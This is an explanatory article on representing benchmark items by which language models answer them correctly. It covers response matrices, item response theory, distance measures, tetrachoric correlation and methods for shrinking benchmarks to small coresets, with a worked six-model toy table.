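# Representing Test Items by Which Language Models Answer Them Correctly

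## The table of models and questions

Researchers use benchmarks to compare language models, the text-producing AI systems behind chatbots and coding assistants. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. For example, MMLU-Pro has multiple-choice questions from 14 fields, and SWE-bench has faults in real software that a model has to repair. Each question or task that receives its own score is called an item. Developers mostly publish only the share of items each model got right, not which items those were.

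Stanford AIMS Lab's *Data*, a textbook chapter on AI measurement, defines the response matrix as a table with one row per system, one column per item, and the system's score on the item in each cell. The score is usually 1 for right and 0 for wrong, but it can be a fraction, either for partial credit or for the share of successes over repeated attempts. A cell is empty if nobody ran the system on the item. The chapter lists a matrix of 48 rows and 12,257 columns for MMLU-Pro, and one of 134 rows and 500 columns for SWE-bench Verified, a selection of the SWE-bench tasks. Each row in the SWE-bench Verified matrix represents a model together with its scaffold, the software that lets it search files and run commands, so high scores in a row may be partly due to the scaffold.

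The values in the cells also depend on the scoring procedure. Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) note in *Every Eval Ever* that LLaMA 65B scored 63.7 on the MMLU benchmark in one evaluation and 48.8 in another because the evaluations used different software. If one table mixed such results, the same model would appear to be two different models.

A model's row describes it in more detail than its total number of correct answers does. *Diagnosing Model–Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (Luo, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compares two models with 70 billion parameters, OpenBuddy and Smaug, on the 5,761 items of BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning tasks. Their totals differ by only seven, but OpenBuddy does better on questions about the order of adjectives, and Smaug does better on logic puzzles about three objects. The totals would not help someone choose between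 the two models for either kind of work.

*Scales++* (Bean, Seedat and colleagues, 2025) states that an item's column of scores can itself serve as the item's embedding, a list of numbers that places the item in a space where one can measure distances. The column is the item's response record, and the fixed set of models that supplies the scores is the panel (some papers call them source models or reference models). A target model is a model outside the panel whose performance someone wants to estimate. A response record does not include the item's wording or subject, so two items have the same coordinates whenever the same models solve them.

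### A table small enough to read

Suppose a panel of six models, A to F, takes a test of seven items.

| Model | q1 | q2 | q3 | q4 | q5 | q6 | q7 | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| D | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| E | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| F | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 3 |

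From model A down to model F, the records of q1, q2 and q3 are 111111, 001111 and 001110. The records of q2 and q3 differ only for model F, so the two items lie close together. Items q3, q4 and q5 each have three correct answers, so their success rates are equal, but their records differ. Models with equal scores can also have different records. C, D and E each answered four items correctly, but only C and E answered the same four.

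The table does not show that items q4 and q5 are yes-or-no questions testing the same skill, or that the correct answer is "Yes" to q4 and "No" to q5. Models A, C and E got q4 right and q5 wrong, so they answered "Yes" to both. Models B, D and F got q4 wrong and q5 right, so they answered "No" to both. None of the six models shows any sign of having the skill, and the two questions have opposite records, 101010 and 010101, even though they test the same thing.

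Something close to this happens in real data. Luo and colleagues mapped the BIG-Bench Hard items using the results of 1,348 models, and the 250 items of one task, Navigation, fell into two separate clumps. One held the 145 items whose correct answer is "No", and the other held the 105 items whose correct answer is "Yes". They caution that the answer itself may not explain the split, because items with different answers may also differ in what they require. Even so, the two clumps are weak evidence for two distinct navigation skills.

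The remaining pair is q6, a chemistry question, and q7, a law question. No model in the panel answered either correctly, so both have the record 000000.

### From human test takers to models

Psychometrics, the study of measuring abilities and traits by testing, used tables of this kind long before language models existed. Its best-known tool is item response theory (IRT), a group of statistical models that predict the chance of a correct answer from the test taker's ability and the item's properties. The first of these properties is difficulty, the ability at which a test taker has an even chance of answering correctly. IRT was developed on human data, typically from hundreds or thousands of people who each answer at most 100 questions. Machine-learning datasets contain tens or hundreds of thousands of items, too many for one person to answer.

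Early attempts to combine the two were small. In 2016 Martínez-Plumed and colleagues fitted IRT to the results of machine-learning systems on sets of 200 to 300 items and got estimates that were hard to interpret. The same year, Lalor and colleagues built language tests from human answers and ended up with 124 items. In *Learning Latent Parameters without Human Response Patterns*, Lalor, Wu and Yu (2019) replaced the human answers with answers from neural networks. They trained 1,000 networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, and 1,000 more to judge whether a snippet of a film review is positive. To vary the networks' abilities, they gave them different amounts of training data and deliberately mislabelled some of it.

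Lalor and colleagues had answers from 1,000 online workers to a sample of the same items, so they could compare the items' order of difficulty for networks and for people. A rank correlation is 1 when two orderings agree completely and 0 when they are unrelated. The correlation between networks and people was 0.41 for the sentence task and 0.33 for the reviews, and a crowd of more elaborate networks raised it only to 0.50 and 0.39. Difficulty was much more consistent between groups of people. When Lalor and colleagues split the human crowd in half, the correlation between the halves was about 0.99 on both tasks.

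One item shows how much the orderings could differ. It pairs "Two dogs playing in snow" with "A cat sleeps on floor", and the answer key lists the pair as a contradiction. No item was easier for the first crowd of networks. It was among the hardest for people, because many understandably decided that both sentences could be true. Lalor and colleagues concluded that estimates of difficulty "may be biased based on who or what provides the labels".

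Difficulty is still a single number per item. *Anchor Points* (Vivek, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2023) moved to comparing items by their whole pattern of results. It grouped the items on which models' confidence in the right answer rose and fell together, and chose one item to represent each group. In 2024, tinyBenchmarks grouped items using IRT.

### What people do with the records

The first motive for this work was to save money, and that remains a strong one. If dozens of items have nearly the same record of which models answer them correctly, running every new model on all of them is wasteful. A coreset, a small subset that represents the whole benchmark, may be enough. Bean and colleagues report that one attempt at this, metabench, shrank a leaderboard's six benchmarks to less than 3% of their original size.

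A target model's results on a few items can also be used to estimate its results on items it never attempted. *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (Krumdick, Wiemerslage and colleagues, 2026) used a new model's results on 16 items to estimate its scores on 112 other tasks, with a mean absolute error below 7%.

Other researchers care less about cost than about what a test contains. They map the items so that those with similar records lie close together, as Luo and colleagues did, and then read the questions in each region to see what they have in common.

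The fourth use is finding faulty items. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) measures each item's discrimination by correlating the models' results on that item with their total scores on all the other items. Models that do well on the other items should also do well on a sound one, so a correlation near or below zero is a reason to check for an ambiguous question or a mistake in the answer key. Among 567 MMLU items and 66 models, one item had a high correlation of 0.84. Two others had correlations near or below zero, and on these some models that were strong on the rest of the test did worse than weaker ones.

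In the small table above, q4 fails this check. The three models that solve it average 2.3 correct answers on the other six items, and the three that miss it average 3. Item q5 also fails, with averages of 2 and 3.3. Both questions may still be sound. The correlations are negative because of how these six models answer yes-or-no questions, and they could be positive for a panel of models with the relevant skill.

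### Where the tables come from

All four uses need item-by-item results for many models, which are surprisingly scarce. Every Eval Ever, the shared repository that Batzner and colleagues set up, covers 22,235 models and 2,273 benchmarks, but its records are mainly total scores, which can't be used to fill in a column of the table. Item-level files are optional.

Much of the research has therefore relied on two public projects. The Open LLM Leaderboard, run by the model-hosting company Hugging Face, has the most models, and *AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) analyses more than 4,000 of them. HELM, a Stanford project, covers a wide range of tasks, but many of its models lack results on many items. By Krumdick and colleagues' count, a 2024 study of HELM's costs by Perlitz and colleagues covered 44 models, 16 tasks and 65,000 items. Hardy and colleagues point out that many leaderboard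 entries are further-trained copies, blends or compressed versions of a small number of base models. Models related in this way form a model family and tend to fail on the same items, so the 4,000 models are equivalent to far fewer independent test takers.

Two collections from 2026 are different attempts to do better. OpenEval, which accompanies *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases*, gathers existing results into one format, with more than 160,000 items, 444 models and more than 10.7 million responses. It is still growing, and the data page of its host, Open Eval Commons, now lists 10.9 million rows. But the number of models per dataset ranges from 11 to 252, and an item with 11 scores does not have coordinates comparable to those of an item with 252. A full table of 444 models by 160,000 items would have about 71 million cells, of which OpenEval fills at most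 about 15%.

WILD, the dataset of Krumdick and colleagues, is smaller but has no gaps. They ran 65 models from 26 organisations on all 109,564 items, which come from 163 tasks in 27 datasets, and used the same software throughout. The resulting table has about 7.1 million cells. However, each item's column has only 65 scores, and the main panel leaves out explicit reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer.

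The number of responses in a collection is a poor guide to what it can support. The Stanford AIMS Lab's *Measurement Data Bank* reports 92.1 million responses over 8.4 million items and 270 benchmarks, but some items, such as the 9,868 in the image-reading test OCRBench v2, have results from only one model. Those results can only divide the items into ones the model answered correctly and ones it didn't. Missing results can also be informative. In the matrix for LiveCodeBench, a programming test that keeps adding problems, 88.8% of the cells are full, and the empty ones belong to older models that nobody ran on the newer problems. Filling them in as if they were missing at random would be a mistake, because newer models also tend to be stronger.

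These tables have the reverse shape of those psychometricians are used to. In *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026) note that AI benchmarks usually have fewer test takers and far more items than human tests, and that the models' abilities may cluster. When a table has only a few dozen models, some of them related, the choice of models can noticeably affect every question's column.

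Researchers can therefore mistake a fact about the panel for a fact about the item. The all-zero columns are the simplest case. Because q6 and q7 have identical columns, a program that shortens the test would keep one and discard the other. That does no harm as long as every target model resembles A to F, since such a model will fail both. But the zeros show only that these six models were too weak for either question. A target model that has learned chemistry and no law will solve q6 and miss q7, and no one could have predicted that difference from the six rows.

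## Turning results into coordinates and distances

Grouping or mapping items requires a list of numbers for each item and a rule for the distance between two lists. Researchers build these lists from the response matrix in several ways, and the method affects which items are neighbours.

### Zeros and ones

The simplest list is the response record. *tinyBenchmarks* (Maia Polo, Weber and colleagues, 2024) used it as one of its two embeddings. In the six-model table above, q3 becomes the point (0, 0, 1, 1, 1, 0) in six-dimensional space.

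A raw record shows which models solved an item, but not how they arrived at their answers. On a question with four options, a model that guesses at random is right about a quarter of the time, and each correct guess is recorded as a 1, the same as a correct answer reached without guessing. Two models that pick different wrong options both get a 0.

Short records also limit how many items can be told apart. Ten models can produce only 2¹⁰ = 1,024 different records, so at least 11,008 of the 12,032 items in the MMLU-Pro test set must repeat another item's record. Fourteen models would allow 16,384 records, more than the number of items, but most of the possible records never occur. If ten models formed a strict ranking, so that each one solved everything the weaker ones solved, there would be only 11 records, one for each number of correct answers from 0 to 10. Real panels of ten produce between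 11 and 1,024 records, and the more the models agree on which items are hard, the closer the number is to 11.

### Probabilities of the correct answer

Many models give each option of a multiple-choice question a probability, so one can record the probability of the correct option instead of a 0 or a 1. This separates two models that both choose the right option out of four, one with a probability of 0.30 and the other with 0.99, and would otherwise both score 1. Using probabilities also makes exact ties between items rare, so even a small panel of models is enough to distinguish thousands of items.

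Vivek and colleagues applied the logit transform to records of this kind, replacing each probability p with ln(p / (1 − p)). A probability of 0.5 becomes 0, 0.9 becomes 2.2 and 0.99 becomes 4.6. They did this to compare items by correlation, which measures how closely two sets of numbers follow a straight line. Probabilities can't go below 0 or above 1, so a straight-line relation between them has to stop somewhere, while logits have no such limits. The transform also makes the step from 0.9 to 0.99 slightly larger than the step from 0.5 to 0.9, although the first step would rarely change a model's answer.

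Vivek and colleagues also found that these long records are very repetitive. They used probabilities from 87 model-prompt combinations on six classification datasets. For each dataset, between two and seven underlying patterns were enough to reproduce the whole table with a mean absolute error of at most 0.1, so an item's 87 coordinates could be reduced to seven or fewer without much loss.

The main drawback is that the probabilities are often unavailable. Takayama and Shimizu (2026), in *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models*, note that some providers don't release them. Models that reason at length before answering have no direct probability for the final option, because that probability depends on the preceding reasoning. A panel built only on probabilities would leave these models out.

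An average probability can also differ from an accuracy. A model that always gives the right option a probability of 0.4 and three wrong ones 0.2 each would have an average probability of 0.4 but perfect accuracy. Takayama and Shimizu found a smaller gap in 22 models that appear on both the Open LLM Leaderboard, which stores probabilities, and HELM, which stores right and wrong answers. The average probabilities were systematically lower than the HELM accuracies. When they counted the most probable option as the model's answer, the results from the two sources were much closer.

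### Item response theory in one dimension

Both kinds of record need a coordinate for every panel model. IRT can describe an item with far fewer numbers. Its two-parameter formula, which Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025), in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, fitted to the results of 102 language models, is

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the language model's ability, b is the item's difficulty and a is its discrimination. When θ equals b, the exponent is 0 and the chance of a correct answer is one half. The larger a is, the faster the chance rises around that point. For example, if two items have a difficulty of 0 and discriminations of 0.5 and 2, a language model with an ability of 1 has a 62% chance on the first item and an 88% chance on the second. A model with an ability of −1 has a 38% chance on the first and a 12% chance on the second. The second item therefore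 separates the two models much better. *Assessing the Quality of AI-Generated Exams* (2025) applies the same formula to students.

Nobody can observe θ, a or b directly, so a fitting program searches for the values that make the observed results most probable. Takayama and Shimizu, for example, adjust the abilities with the item parameters fixed, then the item parameters with the abilities fixed, and repeat until the values barely change. The scale is arbitrary, since adding 1 to every ability and every difficulty changes no prediction. Takayama and Shimizu fix the scale by setting the mean ability of a reference group to 0 and the standard deviation to 1.

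The calculation usually assumes local independence, meaning that once we know a model's ability, its result on one item doesn't help predict its result on another. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) cautions that this assumption can be a problem for some AI benchmarks. For instance, five questions about the same passage would violate it if a model that misread the passage missed all five.

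The fitted pair (a, b) is an item embedding with two coordinates, however many models are in the panel. It keeps the broad relation between ability and success but not which models succeeded. In the toy table, q4 and q5 would therefore have nearly the same coordinates, even though their raw records are opposites. Suppose the formula ranks C, D and E highest, then F, then A and B, as the results on q2 and q3 suggest. Two of the three strongest models solve q4 and one solves q5, while one of the two weakest solves each. Success on either item is only weakly related to the ranking, so both would get a discrimination near zero and a success chance of about one half.

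Grouping the two questions could be an advantage because they test the same skill, but the formula would group them because their results look like noise. It would also group two unrelated questions with coin-flip results.

### Several abilities at once

The multidimensional version of the formula, as Maia Polo and colleagues use it, replaces the single ability with a list of d abilities:

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(α·θ − β)))

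The item now has d discriminations, α₁ to αd, one for each ability. The product α·θ is the sum α₁θ₁ + … + αdθd, so a large α₁ means the first ability matters a lot for this item. A larger β makes the item harder for every model. With one ability, β equals a times b, so it is related to the difficulty b but isn't on the same scale.

Suppose a language model has an ability of 2 in chemistry and 0 in law. A chemistry item with discriminations (2, 0) and β = 1 gives an exponent of −3 and a 95% chance of success. A law item with discriminations (0, 2) and the same β gives an exponent of 1 and a 27% chance. A one-dimensional formula cannot represent this profile.

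The formula can't describe a question that requires some chemistry and some law, and that no amount of chemistry alone will solve. It adds the abilities up, so if an item's discriminations are (1, 1), models with abilities (2, 0), (0, 2) and (1, 1) all have the same chance of solving it. The dimensions also come without labels, so someone has to look at the items with high values on a dimension and decide whether "chemistry" is a fair name for it.

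Maia Polo and colleagues embed each item as one list of its discriminations and β, E = (α, β), with at most 16 numbers. *Putting HUMANS first* (Gan, Held and Yang, 2026), a study of models that process speech and other audio, uses six numbers per item: five discriminations and a difficulty.

The number of abilities to allow is still an open choice. Hofmann and colleagues got worse results with multidimensional versions than with a separate one-dimensional fit for each of their six benchmarks, but their goal was to track models during training rather than to describe items. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* says that anyone who uses a single dimension should first check that one ability drives most of the responses.

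Takayama and Shimizu ran such a check on MMLU, a test with 57 subjects. They used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combination of items that accounts for the most variation. In high school psychology, the first component accounted for 64% of the variation and was almost 13 times as large as the second. In abstract algebra, it accounted for 26% and was only 1.7 times as large. A single ability therefore summarizes performance on the psychology items much better than on the algebra items.

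### Is the shorter description better?

Maia Polo and colleagues give two reasons for preferring IRT numbers to raw records. First, when each item has hundreds of coordinates, the distances between items tend to become similar, so being the nearest neighbour means less. Second, patterns of right and wrong answers can change as new models appear, and some patterns are accidents of the panel. An item's difficulty and the abilities it requires should change less. The researchers add the condition that the formula must describe the models' behaviour reasonably well.

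Gan and colleagues' results don't clearly support the stability argument, though they repeat it. They repeatedly divided 18 audio models into a panel of 12 and a test group of 6, used the panel to choose a few items, and compared the test group's scores on those items with its scores on the full set of about 16,000. With 10 items, the correlation was 0.80 for the method based on raw scores, 0.56 for random items, and 0.49 for the IRT method. With 50 items, it was 0.91 for raw scores and 0.86 for IRT. With 200 items, IRT was marginally ahead, at 0.96 against 0.95.

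Gan and colleagues suspect that the IRT method overfitted, which is plausible given that it estimated six numbers per item from 12 scores. The comparison reflects more than the embeddings, because the IRT method also filled in missing results with its own predictions. Still, the comparison is a reason to doubt that IRT coordinates are more stable when the panel is small.

IRT can also leave an item without a usable difficulty. When Takayama and Shimizu analyzed MMLU, they required every discrimination to be zero or higher, and 3,697 of the 14,042 items ended up at exactly zero, including 392 of the 895 items on moral scenarios. The fitted chance of solving such an item is the same at every ability, so it never passes through one half and the difficulty is undefined. When the discrimination is only slightly above zero, the difficulty is defined but can be implausibly large.

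The form (α, β) avoids this problem, because an item with a flat curve has an α of zero and a β that matches its success rate. Using (a, b) instead means leaving out about a quarter of MMLU or inventing a value. Because discriminations are restricted to non-negative values, an item that stronger models tend to miss gets the same zero as an item unrelated to ability, even though the first may have a mistake in its answer key.

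Items that every model solves or every model misses cause a different problem. No model solved q6, so its best-fitting value of b is infinite. Fitting programs keep b finite by adding a mild preference for moderate values, but that preference then largely determines the item's position. IRT also can't recover any difference between q6 and q7, because their complete records are identical.

### Combining probabilities with right and wrong answers

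Takayama and Shimizu try to use probabilities where they exist without excluding the models that lack them. They keep the two-parameter formula but interpret its result as an expected response. This is the chance of a correct answer for a model with only right and wrong answers, and the average probability on the correct option for a model with probabilities.

 0/1 answers and probabilities then contribute to the same fit, and a model that has both still gets a single ability.

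In the simulations, probabilities improved the item estimates more per model than right-or-wrong answers did. Adding 50 models with probabilities to 100 models with right-or-wrong answers reduced the error in the estimates slightly more than adding another 100 models with right-or-wrong answers. But adding models with right-or-wrong answers to 100 models with probabilities at first made the estimates worse, because the method gives the noisier right-or-wrong data the same weight as the probabilities.

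They then combined 6,465 entries from the Open LLM Leaderboard, 57 from HELM and the 22 models that appear in both. This put models such as Claude 3 Sonnet and Gemini 1.0 Pro, for which they had only right and wrong answers, on the same scale as the rest. For the 22 shared models, the typical standard error of an ability estimate was 0.13 with probabilities alone, 0.50 with right and wrong answers alone, and 0.18 with both. Combining the data therefore covers more models but is no more precise than using probabilities alone. The method assumes that both kinds of data have the same expected value, but the HELM answers tended to give higher abilities than the probabilities did, so part of a difference between two models on the shared scale may come from the type of data.

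### Two ways to measure distance

The simplest distance between two items is the Manhattan distance, the sum of the absolute differences between their coordinates. For raw records, this is the number of models that solved exactly one of the two items. The ordinary straight-line distance is the square root of that number, so it ranks pairs of items in the same order.

The alternative is to use the correlation r between the two records and take 1 − r as the distance, as Vivek and colleagues do. The distance is then 0 for a perfect positive correlation, 1 for no correlation and 2 for a perfect negative one. For the toy table, the two measures give these results:

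| Pair | Models with different results | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| q2 and q3 | 1 | 0.71 |
| q2 and q4 | 3 | 0 |
| q4 and q5 | 6 | −1 |
| q1 and q6 | 6 | undefined |
| q6 and q7 | 0 | undefined |

The measures order the first three rows the same way. They agree exactly whenever half of the panel solves each item, because the correlation is then 1 minus twice the share of models with different results. Both also put q4 and q5 as far apart as possible. Within this panel, every model that solves one of these two items fails the other, so a model's result on q4 perfectly predicts its result on q5, but a distance based on r treats this negative correlation as maximum dissimilarity.

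The last two rows are undefined because correlation divides by the spread of each record, and a record of all ones or all zeros has no spread. Anyone who uses correlation has to drop q1, q6 and q7 or place them by some other rule. Takayama and Shimizu dropped 660 MMLU items from their correlation analysis because the items' results were constant in at least one of the two sources. The Manhattan distance is defined for such items, but it places q6 and q7 at the same point.

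In *Beyond One-Size-Fits-All*, Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue that correlation assumes a straight-line relation, which may not hold for records of zeros and ones. They compared the distances on five benchmarks by using each distance to choose 30 items and then estimating other models' full scores from those items. The mean absolute error averaged 0.032 with correlation, 0.028 with cosine distance (which depends on the angle between two records) and 0.027 with Manhattan distance.

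The results on individual benchmarks fit their argument fairly well. On GSM8K, a set of mathematics problems marked right or wrong, Manhattan distance lowered the error from 0.041 to 0.033 and also ranked the models better. On HellaSwag, where the records were probabilities, the errors were nearly equal, at 0.019 and 0.018. On ARC Challenge, also recorded as probabilities, Manhattan gave the smaller error but correlation ranked the models slightly better. The choice of distance seems to matter most for raw records.

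### Why difficulty limits correlation

Two raw records have a correlation of 1 only if they are identical, which requires equal success rates. An easy item and a hard one therefore cannot correlate perfectly, even if they test the same ability.

Suppose 90 of 100 models solve one item and 50 solve another. The closest possible agreement is that all 50 models that solve the hard item also solve the easy one. Then 50 models solve both, 40 solve only the easy item and 10 solve neither. The share that solves both is 0.50, and it would be 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 if the items were unrelated. The difference, 0.05, is the covariance. Dividing it by the two standard deviations, 0.3 and 0.5, gives a correlation of 0.33, and no arrangement of the results can give a higher one. In general, if p₁ is the success rate of the easier item and p₂ that of the harder one, the maximum is

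r = √( p₂(1 − p₁) / (p₁(1 − p₂)) )

Items q2 and q3 have a correlation of 0.71, the highest that success rates of 4/6 and 3/6 allow, because every model that solves q3 also solves q2.

*The Factorial Interpretation of Test Difficulty* (Ferguson, 1941) describes this effect and adds that differences in difficulty show up as extra factors in an analysis of the correlations. A factor is a hidden variable meant to explain why some items go together. A researcher could therefore mistake a group of easy items and a group of hard items for two abilities. *On the Relevance of Assumptions Associated with Classical Factor Analytic Approaches* (Kasper and Ünlü, 2013) describes a simulation by Green that used ordinary correlations between right and wrong answers. The analyses generally found too many factors, as one would expect from this effect.

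Switching to Manhattan distance doesn't solve the problem. The easy and the hard item in the example differ for 40 models, although their results agree as well as they can given how many models solve each. Two unrelated items, each solved by 90 models, would differ for only about 18 and so be much closer together. Correlation ranks these two pairs correctly, with 0.33 for the first and about 0 for the second, but it ranks other pairs wrongly. Two items that are each solved by 50 models have a correlation of 0.40 when 30 of the 100 models solve only one of them, which is higher than the 0.33 for the easy and the hard item.

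Probability records don't have this ceiling. Suppose three models assign the correct answer probabilities of 0.12, 0.27 and 0.50 on a hard item, and 0.50, 0.73 and 0.88 on an easier one. The logits are −2, −1 and 0 for the hard item and 0, 1 and 2 for the easier one, so the correlation between the two items' logits is 1 despite the difference in difficulty.

### Tetrachoric correlation

When only right and wrong answers are available, the standard method in psychometrics is the tetrachoric correlation, which estimates how strongly two items would correlate if the continuous quantity behind each answer were visible. In Takayama and Shimizu's description, each model has a hidden score on each item and answers correctly if that score is above the item's threshold. If hidden scores follow a standard normal distribution, the share of wrong answers determines the threshold, which is −1.28 for an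 item that 10% of models miss and 0 for one that half of them miss. The method then assumes that the two hidden scores follow a joint normal distribution and finds the correlation that best reproduces how many models solved both items, only the first, only the second, or neither.

In the example with 100 models, a hidden correlation of 1 predicts exactly the observed split of 50, 40, 0 and 10. The tetrachoric correlation is therefore 1, whereas the ordinary correlation was 0.33. The thresholds now account for the difference in difficulty between the two items.

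This method relies on assumptions that nobody can check from the answers. It assumes that each answer reflects a continuous hidden score and that these scores are jointly normal, which is doubtful for a panel that consists of a few clusters of related models. The thresholds also don't allow for lucky guesses. Constant items such as q6 still must be removed, because their answers contain no information about any correlation.

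Very easy and very hard items are a problem even when they aren't constant. *Searching for G*, an analysis of a reasoning test taken by people, notes that unbalanced items can cause large errors in tetrachoric estimates, and raises this concern about items with success rates between 76% and 91%. Small panels make this worse. The estimate for q2 and q3 reaches 1 only because none of the six models solved q3 and missed q2, and one more model could change that.

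Tetrachoric correlations may not be better than ordinary correlations at finding the number of abilities. Kasper and Ünlü report that Carroll recommended them for right and wrong answers, but that ordinary correlations were much better at recovering the true number when Collins and colleagues later tested both on simulated data with three abilities.

Even a well-estimated tetrachoric correlation includes the randomness of individual answers. Takayama and Shimizu simulated 100 models whose results on 100 items depended on a single ability. The first principal component accounted for all of the variation when they used the exact probabilities of a correct answer, but only 49% when they used tetrachoric correlations computed from right and wrong answers. A researcher who found such a figure in a real benchmark could wrongly conclude that half of the variation came from other abilities.

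## Choosing a short test and predicting the full score

Shortening a benchmark takes two steps. The first is to choose a coreset using the panel's response matrix. The second is to test the target model on only the coreset and use a formula to estimate its full benchmark score from the results. *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression* (Bowyer, Locatelli and Cao, 2026) describes earlier methods this way. Separating the steps is useful because a method can choose good items and still combine the results badly.

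The simplest method is to pick items at random and report the share the target model gets right. If a model's true accuracy is 60%, a random test of 100 items will be off by about 4 percentage points on average. Random selection requires no setup. Most other methods need a panel of models that has already answered the full benchmark (Scales++ is an exception), so they are worth using only if they are clearly more accurate than random selection.

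### Anchor Points

Anchor Points, a 2023 method by Vivek and colleagues, selects items that represent many others. It measures the distance between two items as 1 − r, where r is their correlation, and uses K-medoids clustering to divide the items into K groups, each centred on one of its own items. To minimise the total distance from items to their centres, the algorithm starts with provisional centres, assigns each item to the nearest one, and swaps a centre for another item whenever that reduces the total. The final centres are the anchor points.

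Each anchor point has a weight equal to its group's share of the benchmark. The target model's score is the weighted average of the probabilities it gives to the correct answers on the anchor points. Suppose a 100-item benchmark has groups of 50, 30 and 20 items, and the model gives probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.2 to the correct answers on their respective anchor points. The score is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.67, while the unweighted average would be 0.57.

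Vivek and colleagues intended this score only for ranking models. The 0.67 isn't an estimate of accuracy, because it averages probabilities and an anchor can correlate perfectly with much easier items.

Each of the 100 test runs of Anchor Points used ten of the 87 model-prompt combinations, chosen at random, as the panel and ranked the other 77 using between 1 and 30 items. The measure of accuracy was Kendall's τ, the share of model pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order. Averaged over the test lengths and six datasets, τ was about 0.61 for Anchor Points and 0.53 for random items. Anchor Points raised τ from 0.37 to 0.48 on one dataset, but only from 0.69 to 0.73 on another. The method stopped improving as the number of anchors approached 100, and with larger sets of anchors it could do worse than random choice.

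### tinyBenchmarks

In 2024, tinyBenchmarks extended this approach to benchmarks that record only right and wrong answers. Maia Polo and colleagues group the items with K-means clustering, using either the raw response records or the IRT embeddings. The centre of each cluster is an average that may not match any item, so they use the item closest to it. Their simplest estimate of a model's full score is the weighted share of these items that the model answers correctly.

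Their second estimate, p-IRT, also covers the items the target model never attempted. They keep the item parameters from the panel fixed and find the abilities that best explain the target model's answers on the coreset. The IRT formula then gives the model's chance of success on every other item. Suppose a model solves 62 of 100 coreset items, and the formula gives an average chance of 0.58 on the remaining 900. The estimate is (62 + 522) / 1,000, or 58.4%. Because the formula predicts the results for nine tenths of the items, the estimate will be poor if the formula describes the model badly.

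The third estimate, gp-IRT, is a compromise between the other two:

gp-IRT = λ × (weighted share correct) + (1 − λ) × (p-IRT)

Maia Polo and colleagues set the weight by λ = b² / (b² + σ²/4n), where n is the number of items in the coreset, σ² is the average variance of a model's results from item to item, and b is the typical error of the scores that the IRT formula predicts. They estimate b by fitting the IRT formula to half of the panel and testing it on the other half. The 4 comes from their assumption that clustering halves the random error of the weighted share. As the test gets longer, λ rises and the estimate relies more on the model's actual answers. With σ² = 0.24 and b = 0.03, λ is 0.27 for 25 items, 0.60 for 100 and 0.86 for 400.

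They used 395 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard, three quarters of them as the panel. With 100 of MMLU's roughly 14,000 items, gp-IRT estimated the scores of the newest models with an average error of 1.9 points, about half the error expected from 100 random items. When they divided the models at random rather than by date, the error was at most 4 points for all but one of the 99 test models, an extremely weak one.

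Estimates with a low average error can still be unsuitable for monitoring a training run, which requires detecting small changes between stages. An error of 2 points can easily hide those changes. *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks* (2024) applied the IRT-based estimates to models at successive stages of ten training runs. The score curves were visibly noisier than those from the full benchmark and rose less steadily.

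### From representative items to informative ones

Clustering selects items that represent the benchmark, including its very easy and very hard parts. But if every model solves an item, the target model's result on that item barely helps to estimate the model's full score. *DISCO* (Rubinstein, Raible and colleagues, 2025) therefore drops the clustering and chooses the items on which the panel disagrees most.

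One measure of disagreement adds up, across the answer options, the highest probability that any panel model gives each option. The sum is 1 if every model gives the same option a probability of 1, and 3 if the models split between three options and each gives its own option a probability of 1. This measure counts different wrong answers as disagreement, although a response record marks them all as wrong. The method then predicts the target model's score from that model's full outputs on the chosen items, for example by averaging the scores of the panel models with the most similar outputs. On MMLU, this reduced the amount of evaluation by 99.3%, with an error of 1.07 points.

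One drawback of scoring each item separately is that two items with nearly the same results can both score highly. Bowyer and colleagues handle this by treating the task as a regression, the standard statistical method for predicting one quantity from several others. Each panel model is a data point, its full score is the quantity to predict, and each response record is a feature, a measurement that might help predict it. Choosing a coreset then becomes the old problem of feature selection. With 30 panel models on MMLU-Pro, there are 30 data points and 12,032 possible features.

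### Minimum redundancy, maximum relevance

Bowyer and colleagues select items with a method called minimum redundancy maximum relevance (mRMR). It uses mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. Mutual information is 0 when the quantities are unrelated and 1 bit when one fully determines the answer to an evenly split yes-or-no question. An item's relevance is the mutual information between its response record and the panel's full scores. Its redundancy is its average mutual information with the items already in the coreset.

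The procedure has three steps:

1. Put the item with the highest relevance into the coreset.
2. For every remaining item, divide its relevance by its redundancy, and add the item with the largest quotient.
3. Repeat step 2 until the coreset has the desired size.

The toy table from the first section is small enough to work through by hand, treating its total scores of 2, 3 and 4 as three categories. Items q1, q6 and q7 have no relevance because their records are constant. Item q3 has the highest relevance, 1 bit, because the models with a total of 4 are exactly the ones that solve it, so it goes in first. The next choice is between these three:

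| Item | Relevance | Redundancy with q3 | Quotient |
|---|---|---|---|
| q2 | 0.92 | 0.46 | 2.0 |
| q4 | 0.21 | 0.08 | 2.5 |
| q5 | 0.21 | 0.08 | 2.5 |

Items q4 and q5 tie for second place. If q4 is chosen, q5's quotient drops to 0.4 and q2's rises to 4.0, so q2 comes third. Item q5 falls behind because its record is the opposite of q4's. Items with opposite records count as duplicates under mutual information, but not under a distance of 1 − r.

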